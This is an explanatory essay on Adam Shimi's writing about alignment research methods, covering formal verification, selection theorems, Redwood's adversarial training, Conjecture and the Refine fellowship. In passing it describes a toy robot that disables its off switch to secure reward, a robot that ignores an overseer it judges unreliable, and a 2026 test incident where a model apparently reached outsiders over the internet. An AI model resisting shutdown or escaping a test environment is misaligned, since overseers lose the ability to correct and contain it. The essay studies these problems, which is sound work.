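Shimi called formal methods "abysmally slow" and "abysmally weak" for a job like AGI. His example of slowness was CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. By his count, researchers took two years to verify it, and it doesn't handle all of C. He guessed that designing proof and program together might be ten times faster, which is still very slow compared with ordinary software development.

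Shimi also pointed out that the distributed algorithms Holtman liked to use as examples are tiny. The code for the most advanced ones in use is probably simpler than a student's second or third project in a first software engineering class, yet it is still extremely hard to verify. He saw little reason to expect the same approach to work for the most complex program ever written.

Holtman replied that AI code is short too, since a few lines of pseudocode can specify a modern learning algorithm. Aircraft contain millions of lines of code, but most of it runs the entertainment screens, and engineers can prove properties of the safety-critical parts because those are small and isolated from the rest. He is right about the learning algorithm, but it doesn't determine much of a trained model's behaviour by itself. That behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the algorithm sets during training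 and no programmer writes.

They also disagreed about whether anyone would do this work. Shimi said companies pay for formal proofs only where mistakes kill people, and rarely feel afterwards that the proofs were worth the money. He thought most people building AGI didn't believe it could cause a disaster, and that a careful developer would fall two years behind the others. Holtman considered two person-years a small effort given a risk larger than any plane crash. He wanted alignment researchers to do the work immediately, before anyone had AGI, and publish safety mechanisms that developers could add quickly.

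Shimi's objection about speed may be weaker now than it was in 2021. The CompCert researchers wrote their proof by hand with the help of a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. Such proofs are a kind of code, and AI models have become much better at writing code since 2021, so they could plausibly take over much of the work.

If a proof that once took two years took only weeks, the point about incentives would weaken too, because developers would have much less reason to skip it. Shimi had set formal methods aside because he expected them to need a century or two, while he expected deep learning to produce the systems that worried him in 15 to 30 years. But only five years later, the best public models can often finish software tasks that take a skilled person days.

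### What to prove

Shimi's other objection would hold even if proofs became quick. Proving that a program does what it should requires a specification of what it should do, and Shimi thought a specification for alignment would be about as hard to produce as a proof that P and NP differ.

Mathematicians often avoid this difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians knew they wanted to prove this for more than three centuries before anyone did. The CompCert researchers also knew what they wanted to show, namely that the translated program behaves as the original does. Nobody has a comparably clear statement of what it means for an AI system to pursue what people want.

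This may matter even more if proofs become easier to produce. A proof checker checks every step, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. But it doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the right one. If the AI system also wrote the specification and left something out, the proof would still pass.

Holtman agreed that trying to specify all human goals and morality in one step would be useless. He wanted researchers to prove limited safety properties. He ended the exchange with a list of 13 works that he thought had made progress on this, several of which concern an AI system's off switch.

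Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it finishes its job and none if its owner switches it off, and it considers the two outcomes equally likely. Leaving the switch alone is worth 5 points on average. Disabling it uses up 1 point but guarantees the 10, leaving 9, so the robot disables it. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, which appears on Holtman's list, amounts to giving the robot 10 points if its owner switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10 points and disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. This holds for any agent that maximises its points, however clever it is. But if the switch is broken, repairing it uses up a point and gains nothing, so the robot won't repair it unless the designer separately specifies that it should.

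Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017, modelling a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. If the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 points on average. Letting her decide is worth 6, because she will stop the robot in the bad case, so the robot has a reason to leave her in charge. But this depends on her judgement. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, letting her decide is worth only 2, and if she is wrong more often, the robot does better by ignoring her.

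Holtman admitted that some of these works clarified problems without solving them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Corrigibility* (2015) defined useful safety properties and reported a failed attempt to design an agent with all of them. Holtman still thought the remaining problems were much more tractable than Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on the forum believed.

A harder problem is that these proofs mostly describe an agent that maximises a function its designers wrote down. Alex Turner came to doubt that training produces such agents. If he is right, a property proved for all of them may not hold for a system like Mythos 5.

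Limited properties look more promising for the infrastructure around a model. In the July 2026 incident, the testers had left internet access on. The property "no message leaves the simulated network" is easy to specify, and enforcing it would have stopped the model from reaching any outsider. But if a model needs the internet for its work, its developers must instead specify that it attacks no outsiders, which requires defining an attack.

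### Theory before observation

In *There is no royal road to alignment* (September 2022), a philosopher of science tentatively suggests that alignment seems unique partly because the people who think so are working inside the problem. They might change their minds if they compared it with enough episodes from the history of science. The philosopher argues that theory came first in most of that history. On this view, building AGI as fast as possible is engineering and making it safe is science, so it is not so strange for alignment researchers to spend a long time on theory.

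The atomic bomb is a fairly good historical parallel to alignment, though the essay doesn't offer one. In 1942 the physicists planning the bomb worried that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Nobody had built such a bomb, and if they wrongly judged it safe, there would be no second try. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

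So people have used theory to deal with a possible catastrophe before it could happen. But these physicists were using a theory of atomic nuclei that had already passed many laboratory tests, and such calculations could still miss something. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Alignment has no theory with a comparable record. Theory may often come first in science, but scientists come to trust it through later tests, and Shimi complained that those tests were missing.

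The philosopher reaches a similar conclusion. After trying to make the philosophy of science useful for alignment, the philosopher decided that this amounted to asking for a shortcut, and that empirical work has no shortcuts. The best available advice was to build more models and test them. One reader was more hopeful about philosophy, because philosophers are good at finding unstated assumptions and systems like GPT-3 had just exposed many new ones. Finding such assumptions is close to the task Shimi had already set himself.

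## How the post became a programme of research on method

Many of the disagreements Shimi described in 2021 were between people who had never explained how their methods were supposed to work. The lack of explanation also made progress hard to judge, because two researchers who rely on different analogies between current AI systems and AGI may have little useful to tell each other about the same experiment. Students could become dogmatic about how to do alignment as well.

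Shimi's remedy was to write the methods down. In a series of follow-up posts, he compared a piece of research to a computer program that outputs knowledge, and its epistemic strategy to the program's algorithm. Once a researcher has written the strategy out as steps, a critic can check how each might fail. In the ordinary scientific loop, for instance, the data might be unrepresentative, or a rival explanation might make the same prediction.

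Programmers distinguish a bad algorithm from a good one with a bug in it, and Shimi wanted critics of alignment research to make the same kind of distinction. He also hoped the analyses would add up to a cookbook that both newcomers and senior researchers could use.

### What selection favours

In October 2021 Shimi tried this on the selection theorems of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. A selection theorem is a result about what kinds of agent a selection process, such as evolution or training, favours. Shimi found three parts in each: a selection pressure, a range of environments, and a condition that the selected agents must meet.

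An old argument about betting has this form. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets £1 back whatever happens. To be safe from such deals, her two probabilities must add up to 100%. The selection pressure is the certain loss, and the condition is consistent probabilities. The environment has to include someone who sells both tickets, because otherwise her inconsistency costs her nothing.

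A wider range of environments makes a theorem easier to prove, because there are more ways to penalize a badly built agent. It also makes the theorem harder to apply, because the real world has to contain all those environments.

The betting theorem also covers only behaviour. The gambler might have a detailed model of the weather or just a table of prices, and the theorem holds either way. Wentworth wanted structural results, such as a proof that selected agents mostly contain a separate model of the world. Shimi thinks such results would restore some of the guarantees that alignment loses when it borrows from science and engineering. Researchers still wouldn't have the future technology, but they would know something about how it works inside, so they could make more specific predictions about how it might go wrong.

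A structural theorem can probably give only a statistical guarantee, since a search may always find by chance some odd agent that does well without the structure. Wentworth suggested that evolution and training more easily find and keep solutions that survive small changes, and that these solutions may mostly be modular.

Shimi lists ways to break such a theorem, such as showing that most of the selected agents lack the structure, or that the real process selects differently from the one in the proof. One reader pointed out that these are also ways to test the theorem empirically. For example, somebody could train a thousand small networks and count how many have the predicted structure.

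Shimi had no check for one step in applying a theorem. After proving the theorem and finding a situation where it applies, a researcher still has to work out what its conclusion means for the real system. Shimi thinks most applications of theorems go wrong at this step, and he left it as an open problem. This gap is large, and Alex Turner's doubts about applying his own power-seeking theorems to trained systems are a good example of it.

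Shimi also examined Steven Byrnes's claim that every alignment proposal must trade some safety against capability, for example because extra testing takes time and money. He thought Byrnes's list of examples was a weak way to show that the trade-off is unavoidable, so he recast the claim as an impossibility argument. In his version, the trade-off disappears only if everyone agrees that further checks are pointless, either because they can't catch the problem or because everyone is certain the system is safe.

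### Replacing the parts that don't exist yet

Redwood Research, which does applied alignment research, had the opposite problem from Wentworth. It could run plenty of experiments but needed a reason to think they would help with AGI. Shimi expected its researchers to start from a danger such as deception and build a small version of it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood told him that they start from a technique for aligning an AI system and replace the parts that current models can't do.

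Their main example was adversarial training. In the full version, one AI system searches for inputs that make the main model misbehave, an overseer judges the responses, and developers train the model on its failures. No model at the time could fill the role of adversary or overseer well enough, so Redwood used people for both. It also chose the easier task of continuing a story without anyone getting hurt. At first, Redwood generated continuations and threw away those flagged by a classifier, a model trained to recognise injuries, instead of training a model to write only harmless ones.

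Researchers had done something similar with debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. They ran debates with people in every role and found a tactic that let a dishonest debater cause the honest one serious trouble. The people already had the abilities the models lacked, so the fault had to be in the debate format, and the researchers tried to fix it by changing the rules.

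Shimi concluded that the strategy is useful whether or not the simplified version works. If it fails, researchers have found a hard part of the technique, and if it works, they have practised something they will need later. He usually ended these analyses with a list of ways the strategy could fail, but this time he had trouble thinking of any.

Redwood's project soon supplied one. The team wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, but *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) reports that it fell well short. dmz doesn't count this as a successful negative result either, because poor choices in the training process could explain it. The classifier could also fail simply because it didn't understand that a passage described an injury, and a bigger model might have fixed that without teaching anyone much about alignment. So an experiment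 of this kind can fail without revealing a hard part of the technique. In Shimi's favour, dmz does say that the team learned a lot about running such projects.

### Six assumptions

By June 2022 Shimi was asking what makes ordinary methods work. He took the phrase "epistemological vigilance" from Pierre Bourdieu and two other French sociologists, who had borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. It means constantly making hidden assumptions explicit. A careless sociologist, for example, might ask children to sort their games into three categories she had made up, then treat the result as evidence that the categories were right.

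Shimi lists six assumptions that researchers elsewhere can often make safely:

- **Boundedness:** the problem has known limits. A bridge designer can estimate the heaviest load the bridge will carry, but nobody knows how capable an AI system could become.
- **Direct access:** researchers can experiment on the thing itself. A physicist can heat a fluid and watch it, whereas a geologist can't rerun the past.
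- **Iteration:** failures are survivable. Parts of the Apollo rockets broke constantly in tests, and engineers kept fixing them until they stopped.
- **Relaxed ergodicity:** averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. Random guesses at a four-digit lock succeed once in 10,000 tries, but that average is useless against a burglar who has worked out the code.
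- **Closedness:** researchers can study the system apart from its surroundings. A cipher can be mathematically sound and still leak its key through the power consumption of the chip that runs it.
- **Newtonian response:** a push has a predictable effect. A drug that blocks one signalling pathway in a cancer may leave the tumour to adapt and use another.

Each of these problems also occurs in other fields, from which Shimi draws his examples. He thinks alignment is unusual because all six assumptions are in doubt together and their failures make one another worse. Without a bound on what a system can do, there is no bound on how bad the first failure could be, so iteration isn't safe. Researchers therefore can't simply wait until they have direct access to the system and learn from its mistakes. A system that exploits its surroundings, or finds a way round each correction, also has more ways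 to reach outcomes that looked very improbable beforehand.

The list is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. Shimi wanted people to argue about the assumptions and thought the real mistake was never considering them, although Conjecture, where he was by then working, expected all six to fail by default. The doubts are not equally strong. The systems of 2026 have partly restored direct access. The case against boundedness is that nobody has found a limit tighter than the laws of physics, which doesn't show that none exists. Shimi accepts a limit that researchers find or enforce, and objects only when they assume one because it makes a proof possible.

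Shimi was least happy with the name "Newtonian". One reader asked whether he just meant that complex systems are hard to predict. Shimi replied that the assumption is that someone can predict an intervention's result without understanding the mechanism in detail.

### From analysis to institution

Shimi worked with Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux on a three-person epistemology team at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up founded in March 2022. They interviewed a handful of alignment researchers, including Wentworth and Byrnes, about what slowed them down. In *Methodological Therapy* (2022), Shimi reports that four activities came up often: running experiments, formalising intuitions, fitting separate insights together, and proving theorems.

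The team responded that none of the four is strictly necessary. Michael Faraday, for example, worked out the main principles of electromagnetism from careful experiments and drawings of lines of force, without formalising them. The team suspected that researchers were following "cached methodologies", meaning habits about how research should go that they no longer noticed. It proposed to point these habits out and offer alternatives from the history of science. Shimi warned that replacing a habit without understanding its purpose could slow research down.

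A reader with a background in physics objected that every historical example used at least one of the four activities. Faraday skipped the formalism but depended on experiments. Physicists also divide the work, so a person who skips one activity may depend on someone else doing it. Shimi answered that he meant only that no single activity is always required. That claim is much easier to defend, but the reader thought it was obvious, unless many scientists really do carry out these activities by rote.

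Around the same time, Shimi complained that well-known philosophers of science had looked for a few rules to cover every field. Physicists often guess that an unknown function will be simple, and they are usually right. The same guess would work badly for social processes or advanced machine learning, so he thinks physics has succeeded partly because its problems are easy. He wanted a toolbox that paired each strategy with the circumstances in which it works. Researchers would need something like this to follow his original advice to use every strategy they could "get away with", and in 2022 he still described it as missing.

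Shimi also ran Refine, a three-month paid fellowship in London for people who wanted to develop their own conceptual research. Its goal was to produce researchers with radically different agendas. According to his retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were fairly close to existing work, one was still developing an agenda, one had found an opportunity in building up the field, and one felt they needed more training first.

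Some of this was due to bad recruiting. Shimi had advertised mainly on effective altruist and rationalist sites, so he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. The participants did publish about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Zero out of five may be too harsh a score for three months' work, since even good researchers rarely find a new direction that quickly.

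But Shimi had also come to doubt the goal. He thought that training new people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would actually solve alignment to the next generation. He decided to work on that question with his team instead of running another cohort. Conjecture (2022) wrote that the team's results so far had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". The company judged most of its other work just as severely. By 2024 Shimi had moved towards public argument, co-authoring *The Compendium*, which argues at length that advanced AI should be treated as an extinction risk.

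### Maps of systems nobody has built

Nora Ammann, who worked on bringing other disciplines into alignment, laid out Shimi's problem more simply. Ammann pictures a space of all possible intelligent behaviour and describes three ways to explore it.

In tinkering, researchers work outwards from current machine learning systems by trial and error, as Redwood did. In idealisation, they start from a theory of perfect reasoning and work out what an agent that followed it would do, as in Turner's theorems about optimal agents. In the third strategy, which Ammann calls intelligence-in-the-wild, they study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. For instance, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception, which suggests that training could also produce a system whose goals differ from what it was trained for.

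The layout is useful because it shows what each kind of evidence lacks. A tinkerer has real data, but it comes from existing systems rather than the future ones in question. A theorist's description may fit a future system, but only if that system turns out to resemble the theorist's ideal. Someone who studies evolution also has real data, but about a very different process.

In this case, the influence is documented. Ammann recommended Shimi's original essay to readers and thanked him for comments on a draft. *Refine*, Bloom's index of posts connected with the incubator, also lists another piece by Ammann and a co-author.

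In 2023 Ammann and three colleagues developed a related picture with two spaces, one of intelligent systems and one of "maps", or ways of thinking about them. Nobody can observe systems that don't exist yet, so researchers take a map drawn for one region and use it in another. For instance, an economist's model of competing firms might serve as a map of competing AI systems, even though AI systems, unlike firms, can copy themselves. Because nobody knows where in the first space dangerous systems will appear, the group thought one promising approach was to look for maps general enough to apply wherever they do.

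Their footnotes cite Shimi's list of assumptions and his case for using many strategies. But some of the ideas came from an older project on reasoning about AGI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the citations show a connection to Shimi's work but not that the idea came from him.

Newer work can share a subject with Shimi's post without having been influenced by it. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, part of a series on what a mature science of alignment would look like, discusses the suspicion that alignment is a philosophical problem as well as a scientific one. Shimi defended philosophical methods in 2021, but alignment researchers were already discussing that suspicion before he wrote.

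### Using a method and checking it

In August 2022 a writer on the EA Forum accepted Shimi's account of the problem but argued that having many strategies doesn't solve it. An engineer whose design works doesn't need to worry much about a doubtful assumption in her theory. An alignment researcher can't run that check on AGI. She can prove more theorems or train more models without learning whether theorems or models of that kind apply to the system she is worried about. Two groups could both make steady progress by their own standards while at least one of them was taking a mistaken approach.

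The writer called work within an agenda "rowing" and work on whether the agenda makes sense "steering", and wanted more steering. For example, researchers could state their assumptions more clearly and invite others to attack them. This is the most serious criticism of Shimi's pluralism, because adding strategies also adds unchecked assumptions.

Shimi's lists of failure points are a partial answer, and the writer cites them as an example of what the field needs. Critics can use them to decide where to look, and some of the entries for selection theorems describe tests that people can run now. But naming a weak point doesn't show whether the argument fails there, and a list can include only the weak points its author thinks of. Shimi struggled to find a way for Redwood's strategy to fail, and Redwood ran into one within a year. He also had no check to list for the step he considered most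 dangerous for selection theorems.

One commenter thought most steering wasn't worthwhile, because only experienced researchers could do it well and they would have to stop doing research. The commenter preferred to concentrate on whether evidence from weaker AI systems carries over to AGI, since if it does, researchers can test and discard theories in the usual way. The commenter also argued that it would be surprising if evidence from a system just short of AGI suddenly stopped applying. The writer agreed that this was the key question but doubted that anyone could answer it in general. It might be easier to answer for one research agenda at a time, for example by asking how much the study of today's models' inner workings can tell us about AGI.
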